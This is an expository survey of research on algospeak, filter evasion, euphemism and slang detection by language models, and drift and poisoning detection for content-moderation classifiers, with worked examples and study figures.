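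A filter that treats "unalive" as a sign of evasion will become less accurate as the word spreads into ordinary use. In a hypothetical example, people at first write the word 10,000 times a month, and 9,000 of those uses are attempts to avoid a filter. Later they write it 100,000 times a month, and 20,000 of those uses are evasive. Evasive uses have more than doubled, but their share has dropped from 90% to 20%, so four out of five of the filter's flags are now wrong.

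The correct label for harm need not change. McMillan quotes an example from Dictionary.com, "The point of the game is to unalive all enemies", which was harmless when "unalive" was new and is still harmless. A classifier trained to detect harm therefore only has to learn a new word, whereas one trained to detect evasion is subject to concept drift in the strict sense, and some of its old labels are now wrong.

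Ignoring "unalive" would also be a mistake, because a pupil who knows that word but not "suicide" may use it to ask for help, and a filter that doesn't recognize it could miss the message. A filter should treat "unalive" as a synonym for the words it replaces, then use the rest of the sentence to classify the message. This only works if the filter can already distinguish a threat from talk about a video game when someone writes "kill".

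### The trade-off between detection and comprehension

"Unalive" spread easily because most people can work out what it means. A more obscure word might get past a filter more reliably, but fewer readers would understand it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) turns this trade-off into a testable model. It starts from the psychologist Herbert Clark's distinction between the people a speaker addresses and bystanders who overhear. In algospeak, the people addressed are human readers and the bystander is the filter.

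Let d be the amount of rewording in a message, and U(d) the share of readers who still understand it. Fillies and colleagues propose a logistic curve:

U(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(α(d − β))).

When d is well below β, the exponential is close to 0 and nearly everyone understands. When d = β, the exponential is 1, so U is one half. The value of α determines how sharply comprehension falls around this midpoint. Readers who share more background with the writer can follow more rewording, so they have a higher β. Detection follows a similar curve, D(d), with its own slope and midpoint.

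If the midpoint for detection comes before the midpoint for comprehension, there is a range in which most messages get past the filter and most readers still understand them. If the order is reversed, most readers lose the meaning while the filter is still catching most messages.

To measure the two midpoints, the researchers wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, all of which GPT-4o labelled as false. GPT-4o also identified the six words in each sentence that most influenced its classification. A researcher then reworded each sentence at five levels, from about 10% to about 50% of the text, starting with the most influential words. Repeating this with seven strategies produced 700 test items (20 × 5 × 7). The strategies included respelling, abbreviations, emojis, paraphrase and code words, and came from a classification of the 70 terms in the TikTok interviews.

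Seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI then did two tasks. In the detection task, each model decided whether a sentence contained misinformation. In the comprehension task, each model tried to reconstruct the original words, and an answer counted as correct only if it was at least 95% similar to them.

For GPT-4o-mini, code words reached the detection midpoint at about 2.7 substitutions and the comprehension midpoint at about 0.85. The 0.85 comes from the fitted curve and means that a single code word was enough to hide the meaning more often than not. An appendix to the paper gives 3.7 instead of 2.7 for detection, but comprehension fails first with either figure, as it did for code words in all seven models.

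Based on the fitted curves, GPT-4o-mini would still detect about 74% of the misinformation with two code words, but would recover the meaning less than 1% of the time. Fillies and colleagues suggest that a malicious writer would try to maximise U(d) × (1 − D(d)), the chance that a message is understood but not detected, assuming the two outcomes are independent. For code words and GPT-4o-mini, this product never exceeds about 3%.

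Other strategies gave different results. When the researchers respelled words as other words, GPT-4o-mini's midpoints were 4.2 for detection and 4.6 for comprehension, so comprehension held up to a slightly higher level than detection. The difference is small, and the comprehension curve fits the data only moderately well. Swapping letters for similar-looking characters hardly affected either task. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of those sentences at the highest level, which agrees with the TikTok creators' impression that such spellings no longer fool the filter.

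The main weakness is that the study used language models in place of human readers. Each model was given a single sentence without context, containing code words that a researcher had invented and no community had used. A teenager who has seen "unalive" a hundred times does not have to work out what it means. The midpoint of 0.85 is therefore closer to a stranger's first encounter with a code than to a regular reader's experience. The 95% similarity requirement was also strict, since a reader can follow a sentence without recovering every word.

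All 700 items were misinformation about COVID-19, so the experiment included no harmless sentences reworded in the same way. A model that flagged every strange-looking sentence would have scored perfectly on detection. Fillies and colleagues think models may sometimes flag an unusual pattern without understanding it. If so, part of the measured detection is a response to unfamiliar wording, and the same models would probably flag harmless slang too. Adding 20 true sentences about COVID-19, reworded with the same seven strategies, would show how much of the detection depends on the misinformation rather than the wording.

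If the trade-off holds for people, adding popular algospeak to a filter may catch mostly people with harmless content, while the groups that most need watching remain hard to understand. A sex educator who wants a large audience has to choose words that strangers can understand, and moderators can easily learn those words too. A small group that shares a private code can use much more obscure language.

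### What Roblox's chat filter masked and missed

Creators on TikTok had to guess what the filter flagged, but players on the gaming platform Roblox can see immediately which text was flagged. Roblox has nearly 144 million daily users, many of them children. Its filter checks each chat message before other players see it and replaces any flagged text with hash marks.

Kaushik, Hasan and their colleagues (2026) examined this filter from the outside in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*. Roblox provides no way to download chat, so they recorded 336 hours of it from the screen on public servers and transcribed it with text-recognition software. They covered four popular games, each in one version for players aged 9 and over and another for players aged 13 and over. They collected 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked at least part of 88,273 messages, or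 4.3%.

Because the researchers saw the chat only after Roblox had filtered it, they could not read the text behind the hash marks or tell how many of those 88,273 lines were harmless. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about the filter's false positive rate, though it provides plenty about what the filter missed.

To find harmful messages that had got through the filter, the researchers divided the chat into blocks of about 50 lines and ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on each block. It flagged 7,254 conversations. On 2,000 conversations the researchers had labelled themselves, the model found 71% of the unsafe ones, but only 31% of its flags were correct. The researchers then read 440 of the flagged conversations and judged 322 (73%) to be unsafe. This share is probably higher than 31% because they read only conversations that the model had labelled unsafe with high confidence. For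 sexual content, 41 of the 80 flags they checked were false alarms.

These figures are too uncertain to show how common harmful chat is on Roblox, but the conversations show where the filter fails. It usually masked isolated explicit words. It often missed harm that developed over several messages, such as bullying or grooming, in which an adult or older player gains a child's trust to exploit them. A stranger can ask a child's age, compliment them and suggest moving to another app without writing a forbidden word. This doesn't rely on unusual wording to evade the filter, so a better list of code words would not catch it.

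The researchers also followed 94 players whose messages the filter had repeatedly masked, and read 12,612 of their messages. These players often showed adversarial drift within a single conversation. After the filter masked something, they tried again with a different spelling or another word, spread the meaning over several messages, or tried one version after another until something got through. The hash marks helped them by showing which part had failed.

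A masked message followed by a reworded version from the same player is much stronger evidence of evasion than an odd spelling alone. It is also better evidence about an individual than the Instagram data. Roblox could use these sequences routinely because it has the original text of every masked message.

Even so, unusual wording in this chat has other causes. Children misspell words and send half a sentence at a time without trying to hide anything. The transcription software also introduced errors, such as "easv nass" in one transcript, where the player had almost certainly typed "easy pass". A reader looking for disguised words could mistake such an error for an attempt to evade the filter.

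A player who deliberately gets around the filter may not mean any harm. One of the 94 reworded a sentence to tell others their name. Another said they wanted to die, sending the statement in pieces after the filter had masked a whole message. The study accurately classifies both as attempts to bypass moderation, but the second player may have needed help. If a filter only hides such a message, friends who might respond won't see it.

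Kaushik and Hasan recommend judging whole conversations instead of single messages. Doing this for every player would be expensive, so they suggest using a slower, more capable model only for players whose messages the filter has masked many times, and sharing records of the masking between games. A small number of players accounted for most of the masked messages, so effort is probably most useful there.

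However, the proposal could turn a small bias in the first filter into a large one. Suppose that Roblox applies stricter checks after seven masked messages, the minimum for including a player in the study. Two children each send 200 harmless messages. The filter wrongly masks 1% of the first child's messages and 3% of the second's, because the second child writes in a dialect that was rare in the training data. If the errors are independent, the first child has about a 0.4% chance of reaching seven and the second about a 39% chance, so a threefold difference in error rates leads to a roughly ninetyfold difference in the chance of stricter checks. Roblox could reduce this risk by having a person review some of the masked messages before counting them against a player.

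### Whether algospeak shelters abuse

According to *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms*, people traditionally associated algospeak with extremists, harassers and spreaders of misinformation, but increasingly see it as resistance to unjust moderation. The TikTok creators' experience supports the newer view, because they were not trying to break the rules and many would have preferred to write "sex" or "lesbian". Disguising a word also has a drawback for them, since it can make health information harder to understand or find.

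The older view still has support. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) describes TikTok accounts that use coded language both to evade moderation and to strengthen group identity. Hughes and colleagues, who are sympathetic to algospeak, acknowledge that racists can use the same devices as the Black creators who invented many of them. Shaveet and colleagues describe eating-disorder videos that use an ordinary, positive-sounding word as a signal for members to post their weight in the comments.

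In *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms*, Haime and Biddle (2025) searched Instagram, TikTok and Tumblr using both plain and coded terms. Plain searches for suicide and self-harm showed no posts and offered sources of support. Searches for coded terms about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders led to graphic and harmful posts on all three platforms, and to further coded tags. Part of this contrast is automatic, since a blocked search cannot return anything harmful. Still, the platforms had protected people who used plain words while leaving the material available to anyone who knew the coded terms.

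The researchers tried the same coded terms on Tellmi, a small mental health platform for young people where humans moderate everything, and found no harmful discussions. This is partly because Tellmi doesn't allow posts between 11 p.m. and 8:30 a.m., when its moderators are offline. TikTok could hardly do the same, and an overnight ban on posting might leave someone in distress at 2 a.m. with nowhere to write.

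Coded tags can also lead to helpful material. Grant-Allen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content on TikTok*, studied 188 popular videos under ten tags about self-harm and suicide, several of them misspelled or coded. Some videos glamorised self-harm, while others mourned someone who had died or encouraged viewers to recover. One recovery video listed "accidental unalive" among the dangers of self-harm, so a filter that blocked "unalive" would have hidden a warning.

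Some of the misspellings may not have been evasion. The tag #suicideawarness had 303.7 million views, but the correctly spelled #suicideawareness had 876.8 million and also returned videos. Since the correct spelling worked, many of the people who left out an "e" had probably made a mistake.

Abusive algospeak doesn't always contain strange words. In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, Agarwal and Falade (2026) studied "toxic algospeak", coded language that conveys harm while evading detection, in Reddit discussions of climate change. From 721,236 discussions, they analysed 13,780 posts that scored highly on a measure of evasion. General readers could recognise euphemistic labels, but only experts recognised the misuse of scientific jargon. Among experts, the estimated harm of the jargon was 16.5% lower. They conclude that teaching users about coded language would help with euphemisms, but that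 misused jargon needs moderators who know the science.

This supports the concern that coded language can get abuse past a filter, but a high evasion score does not prove that the writer had a filter in mind. Someone who misuses a scientific term may be disguising hostility, copying someone else or misunderstanding the science. A language model rated the harm, and although it agreed substantially with experts (a kappa of 0.73), an estimate as precise as 16.5% calls for some caution.

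Both views can be true of the same word, and nobody has measured the proportions across a whole platform. The proportions also depend on how the platform treats plain language. Suppose 900 harmless writers and 100 abusive ones use a substitute for a plain word. If the platform stops wrongly blocking the plain word, and 600 of the harmless writers go back to it, the abusive share of the substitute's remaining users rises from 10% to 25%, which makes the substitute a better warning sign. This would not work for "unalive", which many young people would keep using because it is now the word they know.

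## Automatic discovery of drug slang and other euphemisms

A filter can treat "unalive" as a synonym for "kill" only after someone supplies the meaning. Moderators often learn such words by reading posts, which is slow, and users may have switched to new ones by then. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, tried to automate the search. Their program starts with a list of known terms, such as the formal names of drugs, and searches a collection of posts for other words that people use in the same way. It then estimates which known term each new word stands for.

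### From a known term to its substitutes

Imagine an office forum where the known terms are "coffee" and "tea", and someone writes "I can't start work until I've had my morning coffee." The program finds every sentence with a known term and masks the term, which leaves "I can't start work until I've had my morning ___."

The researchers first take BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, and train it further on the forum's posts. BERT then gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. Suppose the five most probable words are "coffee" (0.50), "tea" (0.15), "joe" (0.08), "shower" (0.07) and "run" (0.05).

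The program keeps a sentence only if a known term is among the top five guesses, so it keeps this one. It would probably discard "Where did you buy that coffee?", because the words around "coffee" contain almost no information about drinks. BERT might fill the blank with "dress", "car", "hat", "phone" or "one".

Next, the program adds up each word's probabilities over all the sentences it kept:

w(c) = Σ h(c, m),

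where h(c, m) is the probability that word c fills the blank in sentence m. From the first sentence alone, "joe" barely beats "shower". If "She poured me a cup of hot ___" adds 0.04 for "joe" and almost nothing for "shower", the totals are 0.12 and 0.07. Over thousands of sentences, words that fit only some of the contexts tend to fall down the ranking.

To identify what "joe" means, the program masks it in every sentence that contains it. One classifier discards sentences unrelated to hot drinks, such as "___ is on holiday until Monday". Another predicts "coffee" or "tea" for each remaining sentence. If it predicts "coffee" for 80 out of 100, the program outputs 80% coffee and 20% tea. Nobody has to label the training sentences by hand, because the word removed from each one serves as its label.

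### How well it worked

Zhu and colleagues tested the program on three collections of posts, about drugs, sexuality and weapons. The drug posts came from 46 Reddit communities, many of them about drugs or online black markets. The sexuality posts came from the social network Gab, and the weapon posts came from several sources. The researchers checked the drug results against a list of slang that the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) compiled for police, and the other results against slang dictionaries.

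| Topic | Posts | Correct among top 10 | Correct among top 100 | Best alternative, top 100 | Correct meaning ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1,271,907 | 50% | 36% | 26% | 20% |
| Weapons | 310,898 | 40% | 20% | 18% | 33% |
| Sexuality | 2,894,869 | 70% | 19% | 15% | 32% |

For drugs and sexuality, the next best method was the same program without the step that discards uninformative sentences, so this step clearly helps. For weapons, the program barely beat much simpler methods that compare words by the words around them. The weapon posts included example sentences from Slangpedia, a dictionary that supplied some of the correct answers, which probably made the task easier for every method.

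The scores for drugs are somewhat too low because the DEA list is incomplete. When the researchers examined ten of the highest-ranked errors, five were real drug terms missing from the list, including "mushrooms" and "md". The program named the right drug 20% of the time, compared with 3% for a random guess among the 33 options. The researchers could not measure what share of the euphemisms the program missed, because some words on the lists may never have had their coded meaning in these posts.

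The program can suggest only words that are already in BERT's vocabulary. It can find that "ice" sometimes means methamphetamine, but it can't suggest "le$bean" or a newly invented word. It also suggests only single words, so it misses phrases. In early experiments on hate speech it did much worse, perhaps because people use slurs loosely and often interchangeably with other swear words.

### Shared meaning and unknown motive

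The program would list "joe" as a euphemism for coffee, even though office workers don't use the word to evade a filter. Its highest-ranked candidate for drugs was "cannabis", the plant's botanical name, which does little to disguise the subject. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether anyone in their data chose a word to evade moderation. The words may just be what people in these communities call things. Zhu and colleagues suggest that someone who always wrote "marijuana" instead of "pot" on a forum about drug experiences might be suspected of being an undercover police officer.

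They also tested whether euphemisms could help people evade a filter. For each topic, they took 1,000 sentences containing a known term, replaced the term with a euphemism and scored both versions with Perspective, a toxicity service that will soon close. The average score fell from 0.209 to 0.178 for drugs, from 0.235 to 0.232 for weapons and from 0.612 to 0.522 for sexuality. The drops for drugs and weapons would rarely change a decision, and Perspective measures rudeness, which an offer to sell heroin need not contain. The drop for sexuality could bring some posts under a threshold. But a euphemism can lower the score even if the writer doesn't know the filter exists.

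The program finds words that share a meaning, but evidence of motive has to come from elsewhere, such as the sequences of masked and reworded messages on Roblox. The program might still be useful against people who are evading a filter, because to hide from it they would also have to change the words around the euphemism. That might stop their readers from understanding them too, a trade-off that Fillies and colleagues modelled.

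### What a block list would catch

Zhu and colleagues want moderators to review the program's suggestions, and they call it "hopeless" to ban an ordinary word that has acquired a coded meaning. To save time, a platform might skip the review and block every suggested word. For drugs, the list includes "water", "coffee", "money" and "education". For weapons it includes "phone", "car" and "house", and for sexuality "woman", "children" and "family". The drug list also has "recovering", "addiction", "treatment" and "depression", so blocking its words would block posts from people trying to stop using drugs.

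Most of the right suggestions also have an everyday meaning, so removing the wrong ones would not solve the problem. Suppose 10,000 posts a day on a general platform contain the word "pot". It means marijuana in 3,000 of them, and 150 of those are offers to sell it, which the platform forbids. A block list would remove all 10,000 posts, and only 1.5% of the removals would be right. The other 9,850 would include recipes, gardening tips and arguments about legalisation.

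The same problem affects lists of coded hate speech. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) recommends that platforms add coded anti-Muslim terms to their moderation, and its examples include "abdul", which some extremists use as an insult. Abdul is also a common Muslim name, so a filter that blocked the word would remove posts by and about the people it is meant to protect.

### Telling coded and plain uses apart

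A better filter would work out which meaning a word has in each sentence, a task called word-sense disambiguation. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tried this on dog whistles, which are words or phrases with a second, coded meaning that only insiders recognise. "Soy", for example, usually refers to a bean, but some people use it to mock liberal men as effeminate.

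In one study's first experiment, language models read 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle, and tried to find and define it. Without examples to learn from, GPT-4 correctly judged whether a dog whistle was present 85.0% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 54.6% when it also had to define the dog whistle. Paid volunteers from the general public scored 66.8% and 47.3% on the same tasks.

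The researchers then made the task easier by telling the model the coded meaning and asking which of about ten sentences used it. They repeated each request and kept only the answers that never changed. Up to 96.2% of the sentences GPT-4 labelled as coded really were, though this strict filter missed more of the coded uses.

They applied the method to 100,000 Reddit comments and excerpts from speeches in the US Congress, each containing a listed term. GPT-4 labelled 16,550 of them as coded, whereas a block list would have flagged all 100,000. The researchers checked 400 of the 16,550 by hand and found that 85.3% were labelled correctly. Precision was lower than on the small test set, probably because non-coded uses are more common in real text.

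Models newer than GPT-4 would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would still depend on someone supplying the right coded meaning. For example, the glossary in this study defined "terrorist" as a dog whistle against Muslims, but some Reddit users had begun applying it to liberals.

Most of the remaining errors were sentences that referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it. In 2001, for instance, Representative Cynthia McKinney told Congress that Muslims feared the campaign against terrorism would become a war on Islam. She was drawing attention to the prejudice behind the word, so a filter that removed her speech would have silenced a critic of it. Recognising the right sense of a word therefore isn't enough to tell whether a text is harmful. In the "pot" example, a filter that recognised every reference to marijuana would still flag 3,000 posts to catch 150 sales.

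Dog whistles also show why a coded meaning is weak evidence that someone is evading a filter. Kruk and colleagues describe them as a way to escape hate-speech detection on social media, but the earliest example in their data is from 1900. Politicians used dog whistles to appeal to prejudice while being able to deny it, and they hoped to fool human listeners.

### Slang that adults misread

Young people's slang is a harder test because few adults can define it. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta, who was at a middle school in California, and Giunchiglia (2025) collected 100 expressions used by Generation Alpha, children born from 2010 onwards. They used them to test 24 people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four general-purpose language models.

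| Group | Knew the basic meaning | Recognised possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 11 to 14 | 98.0% | 92.0% |
| Moderators | 72.0% | 38.0% |
| Parents | 68.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude | 68.1% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4 | 64.2% | 38.4% |
| Gemini | 62.4% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3 | 58.3% | 32.5% |

The models did about as well as the adults they might replace, and both were far worse at recognising harm than at explaining the basic meaning. For example, the models misread "is it acoustic", which sounds like a question about music but mocks someone as autistic.

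Part of the gap between the children and everyone else comes from the study's design, because young people also validated the interpretations used to grade the models. The prompts gave the models each expression without any surrounding conversation. "Let him cook" can encourage a skilled player or mock a bad one, and the words alone don't show which. For the safety question, the researchers asked the models to list possible concerns, not to decide whether to block a message. The scores therefore measure knowledge of slang and cannot be converted into a filter's false positive or false negative rates.

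### Words newer than the training data

These models are old too, but newer models' training data still ends at a cutoff date. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) measured the effect in *KoAGE*. They collected 4,271 new Korean words, estimated when each first appeared, and tested 21 models on words from before and after each model's cutoff. Given only the word, the 13 commercial models correctly defined an average of 34.7% of the older words and 11.1% of the newer ones.

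Newer models know more words, but they still know fewer of the words that appeared after their training cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol defined 57.5% of the words from before its cutoff and 19.5% of those from after it. OpenAI released the model in July 2026, but its training data ended in February, so it was already five months out of date at release.

Models do much better with some help. Kim and colleagues gave three recent models about 50 words each that had appeared after the models' training cutoffs, first alone, then with one example sentence, and then with web search.

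| Model | Word alone | With one example | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23% | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 42% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15% | 17% | 52% |

These figures count only fully correct definitions. With web search, GPT-5.6 Sol was partly right on another 23%. Searching the web for every message would be slow, but a platform could search once for each new word and add the meaning to its written policy. This works only if someone has already explained the word online, which is less likely for a small group's private code.

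Abbreviations were the hardest words. *Gapbunssa*, for example, takes one syllable from each of three Korean words and means a sudden awkward silence. A reader who has never seen it has few clues to its meaning, whereas the meaning of a compound is often clear from its parts.

KoAGE leaves out old words with new meanings, but *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) includes 850 of them in Chinese. One is the phrase for "fish farming", which now also means keeping several romantic prospects at once. When the researchers showed models four sentences with the same word and asked which one used the new meaning, the five strongest models were right 96% to 98% of the time, but they defined the word correctly only 55% to 67% of the time.

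The contrast is even greater for the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which chose the right sentence 91% of the time but could define only 19% of the words. It could evidently notice that a word was out of place without knowing what it meant. A filter with this ability could send an unfamiliar use to a moderator, but it would have no good reason to block it. (The results are not split by training cutoff, so some of these meanings were probably in the training data.)

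More examples can make up for much of this missing knowledge. In *IYKYK* (2025), de Kock, Talat and colleagues studied the vocabulary of two extremist forums, one of them for "incels", men who blame women for their lack of a sex life. (The study is unrelated to the similarly named one on reclaimed slurs.) When Llama 3.3 was given only the incel term and a general description of in-group language, 44.7% of its definitions were correct, compared with 90.3% when it was given fuller instructions and ten posts that used the term. Incel slang may be unusually easy to learn, because many of its words reuse the same parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx".

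Llama misinterpreted "roping", which means suicide, as forming romantic relationships, and "going ER", which refers to a mass murderer, as extreme emotional distress. De Kock and colleagues suggest that filtering toxic text out of training data may make models worse at interpreting such terms.

When the task was to decide whether a word belonged to the group's vocabulary at all, adding example posts led most models to find more of the real in-group terms but also to mislabel more ordinary words as in-group terms. Even a correct label is weak evidence of harm, since members use the same vocabulary for harmless subjects. In one post, a member told readers to "gymcel to looksmaxx and healthmaxx", which is advice to exercise.

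## Drift detectors and the problem of naming the cause

A platform can look up a new word only after noticing it. No team can read enough messages on a large service to notice new words reliably, so engineers use drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when recent data stop resembling older data. An alarm gives the approximate time and size of a change but not its cause, which could be a new word of praise among teenagers, a new code among drug sellers or a change to the company's own filter. Each calls for a different response.

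### Comparing recent messages with older ones

Most detectors compare a recent batch of messages with a reference batch from a time when the classifier worked well. They can compare the texts themselves or the scores that the classifier gives them. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a detector that compares scores. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

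D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_ref(s)|,

where F(s) is the share of scores in a batch that are no higher than s. Suppose that 90 of 100 reference messages scored 0.2 or less, but only 65 of the latest 100 did. D is then at least 0.25. To decide how large D must be for an alarm, Leong ran the detector on 50 streams with no shift and chose a threshold that about 97% of them never reached.

Leong then tried five types of shift on four safety classifiers. In 86.8% of the runs, the detector raised an alarm after the shift and raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With batches of 100, the alarm came about 40 messages after the shift on average.

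This test was easier than real traffic would be, because the reference messages were harmless and most of the later ones were harmful. The alarms may reflect a rise in the share of harmful messages (a shift in p(y)) rather than new wording. Leong also warns that the alarms do not show a loss of accuracy. On mixed traffic like a real service's, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless the threshold came from similar traffic. A company's reference batch therefore has to include messages from the communities that use its service. If it contains little African American English, the arrival of many Black users could set off an alarm even though nobody has changed how they write.

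Detectors that track the classifier's errors have less trouble with harmless changes, according to *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025), because new input does not always make a classifier worse. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) survey many detectors of this type in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. A typical one has two alarm levels. At the first, the system starts storing recent examples and training a replacement classifier on them in the background. If errors keep rising and reach the second level, the system switches to the replacement.

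Counting a classifier's errors requires correct labels, which usually arrive late. A safety classifier's accuracy can fall from 95% to 80% with no outward sign, and Leong notes that a company may need days or weeks to find out. Annotators' mistakes also make the count less accurate, such as when they labelled harmless phrases in African American English as offensive.

Tracking the classifier's uncertainty requires no labels. If more scores fall near the middle of the range, the classifier is probably receiving more text that it can't classify clearly. This method fails when the classifier is confidently wrong, and someone trying to evade it has good reason to look for wording that it passes with high confidence.

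### Changes that a detector cannot see

Some changes escape common drift detectors even with unlimited data. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) proves exactly which ones for several ways of choosing the batches of data.

Suppose that a detector continuously compares the past week with the week before it. Let f(t) be the share of messages at time t that contain a code word, and let l be the length of each window. The detector compares the average of f from t − l to t with its average from t to t + l. The two averages agree at every moment only if

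f(t) = f(t + l) for every t,

which means that the pattern repeats with the length of the window. If a group uses its code word in 40% of messages every Saturday and never on other days, each one-week window contains exactly one Saturday's worth of it. The detector never reacts.

A detector with a fixed reference batch would catch this pattern unless the batch happened to have the same average. When Hinder and colleagues built such streams and ran detectors on them, the results matched the theory with one exception.

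The blind spots identified by the proof would be hard to exploit in moderation, because an attacker would have to know the window length and coordinate many people's messages. A platform can also remove most of them by running detectors with several window lengths. Blind spots can be useful, too. Hinder and colleagues also looked for leaks in a water network, where demand changes at weekends. Detectors with one-day windows reacted to the weekends, while those with one-week windows reacted mainly to the leak. A platform could use one-week windows to ignore slang that schoolchildren mostly write at weekends, but it would then also miss evasion that occurs mostly at weekends.

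### Drift that depends on the classifier

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, argue that drift caused by attackers, unlike other drift, depends on the classifier the attackers face. A seller may write "snow" because a filter blocks "cocaine", but could have kept writing "cocaine" if the filter had blocked "snow" instead. Teenagers would probably have stopped saying "groovy" whichever word the filter blocked. Sethi and Kantardzic add that only the malicious data change in adversarial drift, and that attackers always change them to make the deployed classifier fail.

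The Predict-Detect framework uses two classifiers. It ranks the features of the training data (the measurable properties that a classifier can use) by how well they separate harmless from malicious examples, then assigns them alternately to two sets. The prediction model trains on one set and makes the decisions that users see. The detection model trains on the other set and receives the same inputs, but never affects a visible decision. Attackers can send test messages to learn what the prediction model accepts, but they learn nothing this way about the features that matter to the detection model.

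Sethi and Kantardzic give a small example with two features. Harmless inputs have the values (1, 1) and malicious ones (0, 0), and the prediction model uses only the first value. An attacker soon learns that changing the first value to 1 is enough, since both (1, 0) and (1, 1) get through. If the attacker then sends (1, 0), the prediction model classifies it as harmless, but the detection model still detects the 0 in the second value.

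The framework therefore watches how often the two models disagree. Let Dis(x) be 1 if they disagree about message x and 0 if they agree. After each message, the framework updates a running average:

PD_t = λPD_(t−1) + (1 − λ)Dis(x_t), with λ = (N − 1)/N.

If N is 500, the newest message has a weight of 1/500 and the weights of older messages gradually shrink. Cross-validation on the training data gives the normal level of disagreement, PD_ref, and its standard deviation, σ. The framework flags a possible attack when |PD_t − PD_ref| > 3σ. People then label the next N messages. If accuracy on these messages is well below normal, the framework retrains both models; otherwise, it discards the alarm.

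The researchers tested this on streams of 20,000 examples. In each stream, a simulated attacker probed the classifier and then attacked it from the halfway point. The table shows average accuracy over the whole stream.

| Data | No updates | Every example labelled | Uncertainty detector | Predict-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web pages | 68.9% | 93.8% | 68.5% | 91.3% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 74.3% | 97.7% | 73.9% | 96.5% |
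| Handwritten digits | 71.9% | 95.6% | 71.7% | 92.9% |

Predict-Detect performed almost as well as the system that had every label, although it used labels for only 2.5% of the examples. The uncertainty detector never raised an alarm, because the simulated attacker had discarded every attack that seemed likely to fall near the classifier's boundary.

The disagreements also help find attacks. In a test on artificial data where 10% of examples were malicious, the researchers could label only a tenth of the examples they had collected after an alarm. When they chose these at random, 10% were malicious. Choosing up to half of them from the disagreements instead raised that share to 43% and the retrained system's F1 score from 0.72 to 0.86. This would help a moderation team that can read only a few hundred messages a day.

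None of these experiments involved language, and the harmless examples came from the same unchanging pool throughout, so the detector never had to tell an attack from a harmless change. On a real platform, new slang could also make the two models disagree, since neither was trained on it. The labels would then show whether accuracy had fallen, but not whether an attack or the slang was the cause.

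Assuming that only malicious data changes is a bigger problem in moderation, because harmless users also change their wording in response to filters. Sex educators on TikTok wrote "seggs" to get past the filter, as drug sellers do with their own coded words. A word that would not exist without the filter is strong evidence of evasion, but not of harm.

### Poisoned training data

Evasion gets a message past the current classifier. Poisoning aims at the next one: the attacker plants false examples in the data from which the system will learn. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish valid drift, which a classifier should learn, from drift that an attacker has faked in this way. (They call the fake kind "adversarial concept drift", so the phrase has a different meaning in their paper than in Sethi and Kantardzic's.)

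Suppose harassers report every post containing a slur that gay users have reclaimed. If the platform treats these reports as labels, the next version of its classifier will learn to flag the word, even though the gay users have not changed how they write. Many of the TikTok creators suspected that viewers reported their videos out of spite. Self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own labels, adds to the risk because no person checks those labels.

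Korycki and Krawczyk describe two forms of attack. In an instance-based attack, the attacker corrupts individual examples, for instance by reversing their labels. This can make the classifier adapt too slowly or too strongly to a real change. In a concept-based attack, the false examples resemble each other and look like a real new trend. They can cause a false alarm, or contradict a real change so strongly that the classifier fails to learn it. Outlier filters do not help against this second form because no single example stands out.

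To measure the damage, the researchers reversed up to 25% of the labels in 12 data streams, or inserted up to 100 false trends of 250 examples each. Five existing detectors performed badly under heavy poisoning, and the classifiers that relied on them often did little better than chance. The researchers' own detector, a neural network that gives less weight to extreme examples, came first on all 12 streams. The size of its lead is unclear because the formula for their main score measures how much performance a system loses, yet they treat higher scores as better. The published numbers may be the share of performance kept.

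Korycki and Krawczyk expect valid drift to become steadily more common, while attacks come and go and make up a small part of the data. This may be reasonable for network traffic, but it is risky for language, because a small community's slang also makes up a small part of a platform's messages and its use may rise and fall with events. A detector that discounts rare and unusual examples as poison could keep the classifier from ever learning how that community writes. The source of the labels would be a better clue to poisoning. A hundred reports from accounts all created on the same day deserve little trust, whatever the reported posts contain.

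### Estimating why a word appeared

Patterns in the data can help narrow down the cause. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) simulates changes with different causes and finds that they affect the data differently. For example, if only the labelling rule changes, accuracy can fall while the inputs look the same. The causes can still be hard to tell apart. In one case from *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (2025), two groups of examples swapped labels. The average features of each class changed just as they might have if the groups had moved, and comparing the old and new models showed only that the change was large. Identifying the swap required a closer analysis of the individual groups.

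Such methods could help a platform distinguish a new rule from new vocabulary, but they can't separate slang from evasion when both have the same effect on texts and labels. A moderator then needs evidence from outside the text, such as when the platform began enforcing a rule and how people write elsewhere. The research on Instagram's eating-disorder tags used both kinds of evidence.

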